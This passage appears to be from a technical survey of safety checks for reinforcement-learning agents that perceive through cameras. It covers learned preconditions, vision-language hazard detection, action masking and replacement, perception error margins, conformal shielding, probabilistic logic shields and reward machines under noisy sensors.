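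- *Propositions* are the features, such as "position (1,2) is number 1".
- *Preconditions* state when an action is allowed. Writing a 1 in a cell requires that its row and column contain no other 1.
- *Domain constraints* state which boards are possible. For example, no cell holds two numbers.

Nobody tells the network which digit is in which cell. It has to work this out from the labels.

For each image, the network assigns a probability to every complete description of the board. A structure compiled from the domain constraints, called a probabilistic sentential decision diagram, gives impossible descriptions a probability of zero. To estimate whether an action a is allowed, the program adds up the probabilities of all descriptions m that satisfy its precondition φ:

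P(a is allowed | image) = Σ Pr(m | image), over all m that satisfy φ.

Training adjusts the network to bring this estimate closer to the label. If writing a 1 in some cell breaks a rule, the network shifts probability towards boards that already have a 1 in the same row or column. When the agent acts, the program takes the most probable description, removes every action whose precondition is false in that description, and rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions.

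With Han and colleagues' method, between 0.1 and 6.1 per cent of episodes contained a violation across 16 puzzle tasks. In the largest Visual Sudoku, with 5 by 5 cells and 125 propositions, the figure was 2.5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for PPO and 53.7 per cent for an earlier method that learns a softer filter on actions. The comparison with PPO is unfair because PPO didn't have the rules. Two other tests are more informative about the method. When Han and colleagues replaced the compiled structure with an ordinary network, the agent's performance became highly unstable. When they trained on a single illegal move, their method lowered the probability of four related moves, while a standard cost-based method lowered only the probability of the illegal move itself.

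The main drawback for safety is that the network needs violations to learn from. Violations were most common early in training, before the features were accurate. In Sudoku a violation is harmless, but a car would have to learn from having accidents, from a simulator, or from records of past accidents.

Training on the labels also checks only whether the rules give the right answers. If two readings of an image allow and forbid the same actions, both fit the labels equally well. So if no rule mentions a hazard, the network can't learn to detect it from the labels. Han and colleagues leave the case of unknown or incorrect constraints to future work. The computation required could also become a problem, because the compiled structure can grow exponentially with the number of propositions and constraints, although the program has to build it only once.

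### Features proposed by a vision-language model

All the methods so far need someone to name the relevant objects in advance. CORE, the system in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), gives this job to a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. The prompt describes general kinds of hazard but no particular objects. The model lists features, each made up of an object and one of four spatial terms, instead of scoring the whole image.

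The spatial terms don't all mean what their names suggest. NEAR(wet_floor_sign) covers only the pixels of the sign itself, so a constraint on it stops the robot from bumping into the sign but not from walking across the wet floor beside it. AROUND(wet_floor_sign) is the right feature because it also covers the surrounding area. ON marks a surface, such as a pavement or a lawn, and BETWEEN marks the gaps in an arrangement such as a row of traffic cones.

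A second network finds the sign's pixels, and for AROUND the program enlarges that region by a fixed number of pixels. The program then uses a depth camera to project the region onto a map of the floor with 20-centimetre cells. Because the enlargement is fixed in pixels, the buffer on the floor is about twice as wide for a sign six metres away as for one three metres away. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe. The program changes the robot's commands as little as possible to satisfy a *control barrier function*, a constraint that limits how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe area.

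Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in 60 simulated runs in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In 30 of them, the robot's ordinary controller tried to steer it into a hazard. CORE handled 57 runs correctly, and a version given the correct rules in advance handled 59. A version whose rules were written by a language model before the robot had seen the place prevented only 5 of these 30 unsafe attempts, and plain obstacle avoidance prevented none. That language model was in a similar position to a designer who drafts a feature list without visiting the site, although a person who knew the site would presumably do better.

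CORE handled 26 of 30 runs correctly on a real four-legged robot in a laboratory. Most failures happened because the system did not detect an object or put a hazard in the wrong place on the map.

Like a human designer, the vision-language model can omit a feature. On 100 test images, it identified safe regions correctly 91 per cent of the time and unsafe regions 85 per cent of the time. In one hospital run, a wet floor sign was visible in the image, but the model listed only the floor, a bin and a table, and its explanation stated that there were no hazards. A person could easily check such a list, but the robot proceeds without that check.

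CORE formally guarantees that the robot completes at least 90 per cent of its journeys safely. The calculation assumes that the robot gets three looks at a hazard before reaching it, each with at least a 75 per cent chance of detection. If the looks are independent, all three fail in about 1.6 per cent of cases. But if the model doesn't recognise a certain kind of hazard, looking again won't help. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that the guarantee falls to 75 per cent if the failures are concentrated in a quarter of settings.

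The model took about four seconds per image, so CORE has a fast controller use the latest map while the model prepares the next update. CORE filters the commands of a fixed controller and doesn't train a policy. If a learning agent had to wait for the model at every step, a million steps would take about 47 days.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the vision-language model a smaller task, which is to name the one object most likely to get in a robot arm's way. A detector then locates that object, and a control barrier function keeps the gripper away from it. They prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the system identifies it correctly and encloses it completely in a simple shape. In simulation, the arm avoided all collisions in 77.9 per cent of episodes when the gripper could not rotate and in 68.9 per cent when it could. Without the constraint, the figures were 18.7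 and 17.1 per cent.

This is a large improvement, but it falls far short of what the theorem guarantees. Hu and colleagues trace most of the remaining collisions to perception. The model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector misplaced it. The program also sometimes trimmed away part of the obstacle, because it discards the most distant fifth of the measured points as noise. Some collisions involved the rest of the arm, because the constraint covers only the gripper. A better camera wouldn't prevent these, since the features needed to constrain the rest of the arm are missing.

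### Replacing a refused action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to restrict an agent to allowed actions. *Masking* limits the agent's choice to allowed actions from the start, *replacement* substitutes another allowed action for a refused one, and *projection* substitutes the allowed action closest to the one the agent proposed.

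The choice between projection, masking and replacement depends partly on what the builder can compute. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for steering angles but often not for a list of separate moves. Masking needs a sufficiently large set of allowed actions at every step, while replacement by a backup policy needs only one allowed action. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Both are small balancing tasks, so the ranking may not carry over to a driving task or a game.

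Hunt and colleagues chose the replacement at random because always replacing an unsafe action with braking would give the agent no reason to stop proposing it. Proposing the unsafe action would have exactly the same effect as proposing to brake. With a random replacement the result varies more, and they expect the agent to learn to avoid such actions.

Suppose a refused action is replaced by a random choice among three allowed actions worth 5, 1 and 0 points. Proposing a refused action then earns 2 points on average, so an agent that maximizes its average reward does better by choosing the 5-point action itself. But if braking is the only allowed action, as is common close to a hazard, the replacement is always braking, and the agent gains nothing by proposing it itself. An agent can therefore finish training and still propose to accelerate when that is dangerous, so the check has to stay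 in place after training.

The builder also has to decide whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one the program executed. VSRL uses the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues expect this to suit algorithms such as PPO, which learn from the current policy's choices. Algorithms that can learn from any recorded action can use the executed one.

Masking raises a similar issue. Hunt and colleagues considered removing the unsafe actions and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, but worried that this might interfere with training because the agent would no longer be acting on the probabilities it had learned. Han and colleagues also rescale, but they train the rescaled policy itself, which removes the mismatch.

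The timing of the check also matters. Oswald and colleagues applied the same hand-written preconditions to a maze task in three ways. An agent without these rules succeeded in 88.8 per cent of episodes. Adding the rules only after training raised this to 90.0 per cent, teaching them to the network gave 93.8 per cent, and enforcing them throughout training gave 98.2 per cent. Results varied by six to eight percentage points between runs in every case except the last, so only the benefit of enforcing the rules throughout is clear. The program also carried out actions such as picking up a key as soon as they became possible, so part of that benefit did not come from refusing actions. Teaching the rules to the network does not guarantee that it will follow them, because its learned version can drift from the original.

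Hu and colleagues found another problem with adding a check to a finished policy. Avoiding an obstacle sometimes moved the arm into positions that were rare in its training data, such as unusually high ones, where it behaved erratically and failed to complete the task. Training the policy with the check exposes it to those positions.

### Penalizing refused actions

In FOSSIL, Fulton and colleagues tried to discourage refused proposals by subtracting points for each one, but the penalty lowered overall performance and didn't steer the agent away from unsafe states. In Krasowski and colleagues' balancing tasks, however, a penalty improved training.

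In principle, the penalty shouldn't change which policy is best, because the best policy under a check can choose only allowed actions and never incur the penalty. The harm in FOSSIL therefore probably came from the learning process. The agents in the balancing tasks received exact physical measurements, which may have made it easy to learn which actions the check would refuse. The FOSSIL agent had to learn this from pixels and may have become too cautious before it succeeded. Nobody has compared the two kinds of input in the same environment, so this is a guess. Builders who want to use a penalty should compare it with training without one.

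Fulton and colleagues preferred to improve the check. In FOSSIL+, an extended version, the system is given its available actions but must learn their effects, and it builds its constraints from its observations. They report that these constraints were far better than those based on prior assumptions about the world, but describe the experiments as exploratory.

### Whether the best safe policy is still reachable

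Hunt and colleagues' second theorem is that if a learning algorithm converges to the highest-reward policy in the original environment, then adding the check makes it converge to the highest-reward *safe* policy.

The proof treats the check as part of the environment. In this "wrapped" environment, a refused action has the average effect of all the allowed ones. A policy that never proposes a refused action behaves the same with or without the wrapper. Every policy in the wrapped environment also matches a safe policy in the original, which spreads the probability of the refused actions evenly over the allowed ones. The highest reward in the wrapped environment therefore equals the reward that the best safe policy earns in the original.

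This proves that the best safe policy is still available, but to find it, the algorithm has to converge in the wrapped environment. The theorem assumes only that it converges in the original one, which isn't enough. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between an unsafe action worth 10 points and two safe ones worth 5 and 1. A trivial algorithm that always outputs the 10-point action has found the best policy in the original environment. With the check in place, it still proposes that action, and the check replaces it with a random safe one, which earns 3 points on average instead of 5.

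Hunt and colleagues supply the missing condition informally in their appendix, where they remark that any convergence result an algorithm already has still applies in the wrapped environment. This holds if the result covers a class of environments that includes the wrapped one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) states this explicitly. It assumes an algorithm that converges in every environment with fixed rules, discounted future rewards and a limit on the size of the reward. Adding a fixed check to such an environment produces another of the same kind.

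Both theorems also assume a perfect check, which refuses an action only if it could lead out of the largest possible safe set. Real checks include margins for error, so they refuse some safe actions too. The agent can then learn at most the best policy that the check allows, which may earn less reward than the best safe policy. The theorems also treat the agent's observation as the complete state, but a single image of a moving car does not show the complete state.

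Experiments by Oh and colleagues suggest that safety checks can reduce reward only slightly, if at all. They trained a simulated car on two tasks with two imperfect checks. One used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as standing still. The second check prevented every violation in five runs of each task, while the first let some through. With either check, the car's final reward matched or exceeded that of the two methods without a check. The simulator supplied the observations, so these results don't include feature-extraction errors.

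Hunt and colleagues' argument about reward requires only that the check give a fixed answer for each image and action and always allow at least one action. The check doesn't have to be correct. If it omits a hazard, the argument still applies to the policies it allows, but the best of those may be unsafe.

### When the reward favours unsafe actions

Hunt and colleagues designed the Pointmesses environment so that reward and safety conflict. Hitting an obstacle creates new messes, and the agent earns reward for clearing them up. An agent could therefore learn to hit obstacles on purpose, much as some Road Runner agents learn to die to repeat a level. VSRL prevented every collision. But PPO alone finished with a negative reward, so there is little sign that it had learned to profit from collisions, and the experiment doesn't show how well the check would work on an agent that had learned to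 do so.

There is good reason to expect such an agent to find gaps in the check, though neither Hunt and colleagues nor Fulton and colleagues tested this. Suppose the detector overlooks obstacles at the very edge of the screen. The check blocks collisions everywhere else, so the agent gains nothing by attempting them, but a collision at the edge goes through and leads to extra reward. Training strengthens whatever earned reward, so the policy may learn to hit obstacles at the edge, even without any information about the check. It can learn this because it receives the whole image, while the check receives only the detector's list.

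If this is right, a miss rate measured before training can be much too low. Suppose the detector overlooks an obstacle in one screen out of a thousand. If a policy earned reward in exactly those screens, training would make them far more common. Engineers should therefore measure the detector again on screens that the trained policy produces, and repeat this whenever the reward changes.

An omitted feature creates the same incentive even if the detector is perfect. In Road Runner, for example, the policy can see steel shot on the screen and earns points for collecting it, and the position check never blocks it from doing so.

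The incentive is much weaker where harm reduces the reward. In XO, touching an O loses a point, so even if the detector overlooks one, the reward still trains the policy to avoid it. A designer can add this protection elsewhere by keeping the check and also subtracting points for actual collisions. This penalty applies only when the check has failed, whereas the penalty in FOSSIL applied to refused proposals. It needs a sensor that registers the collision, and the agent must collide at least once before it can learn from the penalty.

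## Allowing for errors in the extracted features

If a safety check makes ten decisions a second using a detector that is 99 per cent accurate, it acts on a wrong reading about six times a minute. Many do no harm. The danger depends on the kind of error and whether the designer has allowed for it.

### Four kinds of error

A feature extractor can get an object's position or label wrong, miss an object, or report one that isn't there.

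An error in an object's position is the easiest to allow for, because the check can still test the distance to the object and the designer can add a margin.

This margin does not protect against a missed object. A typical check compares the proposed action with each object on the list of detected objects. If the list doesn't contain the truck ahead, the check never calculates a distance to it, whether the rule requires 5 metres or 50. One remedy is to keep an object on the list for a while after it vanishes from the image, and to assume that it may have moved as far as the dynamics model permits. This helps if the detector loses an object for a few frames, but not if it never reports the object. In that case the designer needs another sensor, such as radar, that fails for different reasons.

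When the detector reports an object that isn't there, the constraint blocks actions unnecessarily. This often does little harm, but braking hard for a nonexistent obstacle is dangerous if another car is close behind. When hazards are rare, false detections can also outnumber real ones. Suppose a hazard appears in one frame in a thousand, and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not a hazard is present. In 100,000 frames, it detects 99 of the 100 real hazards but also produces 999 false detections, so only about 9 per cent of its detections are real. Lowering the detection threshold to catch more real objects also produces more false detections.

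The effect of a wrong label depends on how the check uses it. In Road Runner, a truck labelled as bird seed is as dangerous as a missed truck, because the check ignores seed. Seed labelled as a truck makes the check refuse actions needlessly. If the detector labels the coyote as a truck, the check keeps the bird away from the coyote but may use the wrong speed for it.

### Margins for position and speed

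In the stop-sign example, a car travelling at 10 m/s may accelerate if the sign is at least 11.41 metres away. If the camera can overstate the distance by 0.05 metres, the check has to require 11.46 metres, because a position error raises the required distance by the same amount.

Errors in speed have a larger effect. Suppose the program computes the speed from two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, each accurate to within 0.05 metres. If the first is 0.05 metres too far forward and the second is 0.05 metres too far back, the car seems to have moved 0.1 metres less than it did, and the computed speed is 1 m/s too low.

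A car travelling at 11 m/s then appears to be travelling at 10. The check lets it accelerate at 11.41 metres from the sign, but it needs 13.65 metres, so it overruns the sign by more than 2 metres. Even full braking at that point would not have prevented an overrun, since stopping from 11 m/s takes 12.1 metres. To be safe, the check has to use 11 m/s whenever the measured speed is 10, and then add the position error, which brings the required distance to 13.70 metres. The 5-centimetre error therefore adds 5 centimetres to the required distance directly and over 2 metres through its effect on the measured speed.

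Measuring speed over a longer interval reduces the effect of the position errors, but the result is an average, which is lower than the current speed if the car is accelerating. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², a half-second interval reduces the speed error caused by the positions to 0.2 m/s but adds a lag of 0.5 m/s. The total is smallest at an interval of about 0.3 seconds, where it is still around 0.6 m/s. A car can measure its own speed at the wheels, so this problem matters most for other vehicles, whose speed it has to infer from camera images.

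These calculations assume the worst combination of errors. If the detector places everything 0.05 metres too far forward in every frame, the errors in two successive frames cancel and the calculated speed is correct. The designer therefore needs to know how errors in successive frames are related, as well as how large they get.

A margin also needs an upper limit on the error, and training a neural network doesn't provide one. The network's estimates may be within 0.05 metres on every test image and then be off by 3 metres on a new one.

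### Conformal shielding

*Conformal prediction* replaces the upper limit with an error rate. It uses held-out labelled cases to turn a single prediction into a set of predictions that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use it to build a shield in five steps:

1. Compute an ordinary probabilistic shield, as though perception were perfect. It allows an action if the risk over the next few steps is at most a threshold λ.
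2. Collect calibration images, whose true states are known and which the network did not see in training. For each one, record the probability that the network gives to the true state.
3. Choose a cut-off so that only a small share α of the recorded probabilities fall below it.
4. For each new image, list every state whose probability reaches the cut-off.
5. Allow an action only if the shield from step 1 allows it in every listed state.

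If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the list contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even for an inaccurate network, which produces longer lists.

Suppose a robot is following a line, and the network can't tell whether the robot is on the line or slightly to the left of it. If the ordinary shield allows "left", "straight" and "right" on the line, but only "straight" and "right" when the robot is to the left, the robot may go straight or right. If the list of possible states also includes "far to the right", where only "left" is allowed, no move is allowed in all three states, and the robot is *stuck*.

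Unlike a fixed margin, the list adapts to the image, so it restricts the agent only a little when the image is clear and more when it is blurred. The list can also cover errors that a distance margin can't, such as a missed pedestrian, but only if the model has separate states for "pedestrian ahead" and "no pedestrian ahead". Each distinction like this multiplies the number of states, and the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states. With 15 states there are 32,767 possible lists, so Scarbro and colleagues suggest computing the allowed actions only for lists that actually occur.

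### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated wheeled robot representing an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network sorts the robot's distance from the line into five ranges and its angle into three, which makes 15 states. At each step the robot moves forward, going straight, left or right, with a small chance of making a different move from the one its controller chose. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

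The researchers took 5,500 images with the robot in random positions. They used 60 per cent to train the network and set aside 15 per cent, or 825 images, for calibration. They tried coverage levels (1 − α) of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent and values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for λ, with a shield that looked five steps ahead. At 99.5 per cent coverage, the standard calculation leaves only three of the 825 calibration images below the cut-off, so a few unusual images can determine it.

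The researchers used a model instead of driving the robot. They counted how often the network produced each list for each true state, put these frequencies into the model, and computed the probability that the robot would fail, get stuck or keep going for up to 30 steps. They did this for a controller that picked the worst allowed action, one that picked at random, and one that picked the safest.

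Higher coverage made failure less likely, but it also made the lists longer, so the robot got stuck more often. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot was more likely to complete its run than one with an uncalibrated network and an ordinary shield, which never got stuck. At the higher levels it was less likely to, because it got stuck very often. Lowering λ also removed actions and left the robot stuck more often, but at 95 per cent coverage it got stuck only slightly more often and failed less often.

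Failure rates are low at high coverage partly because some runs get stuck. The calculation ends a run when the robot has no allowed action, so that run can't fail at a later step. An aircraft in the air can't stop and call for help as it could on the ground, so its designer would have to count getting stuck as a failure unless some backup policy is safe in every listed state.

### Why the intended guarantee is missing

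Scarbro and colleagues wanted to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, an action that passes the check carries a risk of at most λ. This notion of risk is already optimistic, because it assumes that the agent perceives perfectly and acts as safely as possible afterwards. They state that they have not established the guarantee.

The source of the calibration images is an obstacle. Their method starts with images from an agent that acts at random and has no shield, and the taxiing study used images from random positions. In use, the network sees the images that a shielded agent encounters, which may have a very different mix of states.

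Suppose, for example, that the 15 states are equally common among the calibration images. For 14 of them the list always contains the true state, but for the other it does so only a quarter of the time. Overall coverage is then 95 per cent. If the shielded agent spends half its time in that last state, coverage falls to 62.5 per cent. Training could make this worse if the agent earns more reward when images are misread, as with the overlooked obstacles at the edge of the screen.

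As future work, Scarbro and colleagues propose running the shielded agent, collecting new calibration images from its runs, recalibrating the network and repeating. Each recalibration changes which actions the shield allows, and therefore which images the agent sees, so it isn't obvious that the process would ever settle.

Even if coverage holds, it is a rate per image, not per run. At 95 per cent coverage, a 30-step run will contain one or two lists that leave out the true state, on average. At 99.5 per cent, up to 15 per cent of such runs could contain an incomplete list. An incomplete list doesn't always lead to harm, because the action that passes the safety check may still be safe in the true state.

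### How risk adds up over a run

Scarbro and colleagues do prove a bound for whole runs, but only for an agent that perceives perfectly. If the agent starts in a safe state, never gets stuck, and takes only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of harm within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96. Knowing that harm will occur in no more than 96 per cent of runs is nearly useless. A bound of 5 per cent would require λ to be about 0.0017, and a shield that strict might leave the agent stuck from the start if every action carries some risk.

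The bound has to cover the worst possible system, so a particular robot may be far safer than the bound implies. Scarbro and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't apply to their taxiing experiments, where perception is imperfect. But it is still a real weakness that the shield allows a new risk of λ at every step, like the agent in the earlier example that took the same risk four times.

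A designer can avoid this by setting a limit for the whole run. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts with a *violation budget*, the probability of harm that it may still incur. With each action, it also sets a budget for every state that could follow. The average of these budgets, weighted by the least favourable probabilities that fit the data, must not exceed the current budget. This keeps the total probability of harm within the original limit.

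This also handles Heck and colleagues' left-or-right example, in which harm may occur in at most half of all runs. Before it moves, the agent can declare a budget of 1 for the left and 0 for the right. The shield can then permit the harmful action on the left and block it on the right. However, the method accounts only for uncertainty about the dynamics. It still relies on the features being correct, so a designer has to handle perception errors separately.

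### Remembering what the sensors no longer show

A check can often narrow down the possible states by using past observations as well as the current one. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, keep a set of all the states the environment could be in. After each action, the program replaces every state in the set with all the states that could follow it, then removes those that don't fit the new observation. Their shield allows an action only if the agent will still have a way to avoid harm from every state in the updated set, whatever it observes next.

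If a car disappears behind a truck, for example, it stays in the calculation as a growing range of possible positions. In one of Carr and colleagues' test grids, the agent has to reach a goal without meeting a moving robot. At one point the shield blocks moves south and east because the robot might be there. The agent then scans, which reduces the number of positions the robot could be in.

The model for this shield needs no probabilities. For a rule about states to avoid, it only has to include every transition that can happen. Carr and colleagues' shields also keep the agent out of states from which it can't reach its goal, which requires the model to contain those transitions and no others.

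They tested the shields on six small grid tasks with a basic learning algorithm called REINFORCE. The table gives the average number of violations over 5,000 training episodes and in the evaluation after training. The last two rows show runs in which they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or gradually.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
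|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem predicts these zeros when the model is right. The last row shows that an agent can learn most, but not all, of what the shield enforces. Without a shield, giving an agent the set of possible states helped it learn in some tasks but did not make it safe.

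This approach works better for hidden objects than for unreliable detectors. If a detector can miss an object in any frame, an empty image is possible in every state, so it rules none of them out. If the detector can also report nonexistent objects anywhere, no image can narrow the set of possible states. A designer could declare some errors impossible, such as missing a truck five metres ahead, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

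Scarbro and colleagues raise two more objections. First, someone has to specify which observations each state can produce, which is hard for camera images. Second, the shields enforce rules that must hold forever with certainty. If a gust of wind can always push an aircraft off course, the aircraft will almost certainly leave the taxiway eventually, so no action would count as safe under such a shield.

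### Weighing uncertain readings

Probabilities allow a more gradual response to a doubtful reading. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply the policy's probability for each action, π(a), by the probability that the action is safe. They then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a) = π(a) · P(safe | a) / Σ π(a′) · P(safe | a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

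The probability of safety comes from a short logic program. The designer writes rules, such as "moving left causes a crash if there is a ghost on the left", and a neural network supplies the probability that each ghost is there. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the network reports a ghost on the left with probability 0.8 and one on the right with probability 0.1. The formula changes the policy as follows:

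| Action | Original probability | Probability that the action is safe | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Left | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The risk of a crash falls from 50 to about 23 per cent. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the probabilities in the logic program. But the agent still moves left about a quarter of the time, towards a ghost that is probably there, even though moving down carries no risk. A probabilistic logic shield blocks an action completely only if it is certain to cause harm.

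Training adds further protection. The formula is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can adjust the policy through it, and the policy can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty that grows as the reweighted policy becomes less safe. In their tests, using both methods led to fewer violations than using either alone.

Yang and colleagues compared their method with Hunt and colleagues' VSRL in two versions of each of three simple games. The detectors were more than 99 per cent accurate on 100 validation images. VSRL needs definite inputs, so the researchers rounded the detector readings it used to 0 or 1. A reading of 0.4 for a fire then becomes "no fire", and the check allows a step that may well lead into the flames. With these detectors, Yang and colleagues' method had 24.5 per cent fewer violations than VSRL.

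Rounding can harm safety, as Yang and colleagues conclude, but it is unlikely to explain most of this result. With perfect sensors and nothing to round, their method had 25.7 per cent fewer violations, almost the same advantage. A missing feature is a more likely cause. In the car-racing game, the sensors reported grass near the car but not the car's speed, so the check couldn't detect when the car was going too fast to stay on the track. Even with perfect sensors, VSRL had 18 per cent more violations in this game than an agent with no check. A fairer test of rounding would also include a cautious cut-off that treats any reading above, say, 0.05 as a fire.

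Looking further ahead improves safety but soon becomes slow. In the ghost game, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations by about 30 per cent. Looking four steps ahead required 40 sensor readings and took 27 seconds per evaluation, compared with 0.01 seconds for one step.

The logic program also treats the sensor readings as independent. Suppose an agent has two escape routes, and each is blocked with probability 0.1. If the readings are independent, both routes are blocked 1 per cent of the time, but if the same patch of glare hides obstacles on both, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent.

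### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

Errors at different times can also share a cause. This matters especially for rules that depend on past events, such as whether a car has already run a red light. A *reward machine* tracks such events using a small number of states. Each event moves the machine to another state and may earn the agent a reward or a penalty. A detector identifies the events, so a single error can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

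*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from a worthless mineral. At one spot, it estimates a 30 per cent chance of gold. If it digs there twice and treats the digs as independent, it calculates a 51 per cent chance of having found gold, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. After ten digs, the figure is 97 per cent. But the spot either contains gold or it doesn't, so the correct figure is 30 per cent however often the robot digs.

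Li and colleagues compared three ways to track the state of the machine:

- The naive method rounds each reading to true or false and follows the machine as though the reading were certain.
- Independent updating keeps a probability for each state of the machine and treats every reading as new evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a network on whole histories with known true states, so that the network can learn how errors are related.

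With independent updating, the robot learned to dig at the same spot over and over. In another task, a cleaning robot had to check that the kitchen was clean before leaving the house. It often stayed in the hall without ever entering the kitchen. Its calculated probability that the chores were done kept rising anyway, because the program counted the small chance that the kitchen had been clean from the start as a new chance at each step.

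One failure of the naive method bears more directly on safety. In a driving task, the car had only a forward-facing camera and received a delayed penalty for running a red light. The agent often learned to reverse through the junction, which kept the light out of the camera's view. A shield that used the same rounded readings would presumably have allowed this. The behaviour is also evidence that training can lead a policy towards situations that a detector gets wrong.

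Temporal dependency modelling gave the most accurate estimates in all four tasks, and agents using it did almost as well as agents that received the true events. However, in three of the tasks its network learned from 2,000 correctly labelled episodes, and Li and colleagues warn that some events may be too rare to learn from. In a safety application, rare events are likely to include accidents.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a program that learns the reward machine itself from noisy events. It turns each noisy record into several possible error-free versions. A logic-learning system then looks for a simple machine that explains most of them. In simple tasks, agents using the learned machine did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written one, even when a reported event was real only 80 per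 cent of the time. With sensors this noisy, performance dropped sharply when the agent had to visit five places in order.

Prob-IRM uses independent updating, and Parac and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. An agent looks for coffee in a grid of 108 cells, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, but coffee is so rare that a positive reading means only a 65 per cent chance of coffee. The agent then walks into a wall twice, so it stays in the same cell and gets the same reading each time. Its calculated probability of having found coffee rises to 88 and then 96 per cent, although it has learned nothing new.

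The correct probability depends on why the sensor makes mistakes. If its errors are random from one reading to the next, three positive readings in the same cell should raise the probability above 99.9 per cent. If something in the cell looks like a coffee machine, the sensor will make the same mistake every time, and the probability should stay at 65 per cent. The update rule is wrong in both cases because it treats each reading as a separate chance of finding coffee.

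Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect in their experiments. But in one test, where all the relevant sensors were noisy, agents with the correct hand-written machine did worse than agents with the learned one. At each step, false readings slightly raised the calculated probability that the task was finished, so the program could end the episode before the agent had finished it.

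Their other tests show that the cut-off and the accuracy of each sensor matter too. With sensors whose positive readings were 80 per cent reliable, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event and the program learned nothing. When the researchers used trained classifiers as sensors, the least accurate of the eight was the one that detected cells the agent had to avoid. Its average F1 score was 0.59, compared with 0.94 for the coffee sensor. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false detections, and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaging over all features can hide a poor result for the feature that matters most for safety.

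Assuming that a detector misses objects independently in each frame makes a safety check look much safer than it is. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1 per cent of frames. If the errors were independent, it would miss the same person in three consecutive frames only once in a million cases. But if the errors occur because it can't recognise people in dark clothing at night, it will miss such a person in every frame, and the chance of three consecutive misses stays close to 1 per cent.

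Scarbro and colleagues' taxiing calculations rest on a similar assumption. At every step, their model draws a new list of possible states that depends on the true state but not on the previous list. But a stain on the tarmac that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next. A real robot could therefore fail more often than the model predicts.

Engineers can check for this by measuring errors over whole approaches to a hazard instead of single frames, counting how often the detector fails to report an object in time to brake. They can also calibrate a conformal method on the worst frame of each drive, so that the guarantee covers all the frames of a new drive together. This guarantee still requires new drives to resemble the calibration drives, and it needs much more data, because each drive counts as only one case. For 99 per cent coverage without listing every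 possible state, they would need at least 99 drives, however many images each one contains.

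## Learning the safety check from images instead

Margins and calibration correct errors in the features a designer chose, but they can't add a feature the designer left out. To learn a check from images instead, engineers collect recordings in which harm sometimes occurs, mark where it occurs, and train a network to predict it from the raw observation. Nobody has to choose the features that predict harm, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm, and the recordings have to include it.

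### Trying an action before taking it

Giacobbe and colleagues (2021) avoided both hand-chosen features and training by using the emulator, the program that runs the game. Their shield tries out sequences of actions in the emulator and rejects any action that leaves no safe way to continue for a fixed number of steps.

He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, point out two drawbacks. The agent needs the emulator whenever it acts, and the shield can't detect any harm that comes after its last simulated step. If a car can no longer stop at a sign but won't reach it for another second, a shield that simulates half a second ahead detects no violation.

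In their own method, *latent shielding*, He and colleagues replace the emulator with a *world model* learned from the agent's experience. An *encoder* compresses each image into a *latent*, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning, and another network predicts how the latent changes after an action. They added an output that predicts whether a latent represents a violation. Before each action, the program simulates several futures in the world model. If too many of them contain a predicted violation, it tries other actions, and if none seems safe, it picks one at random. The simulated futures follow the agent's own policy with a little noise, so the program spends no time on actions the agent is unlikely to take and can look further ahead.

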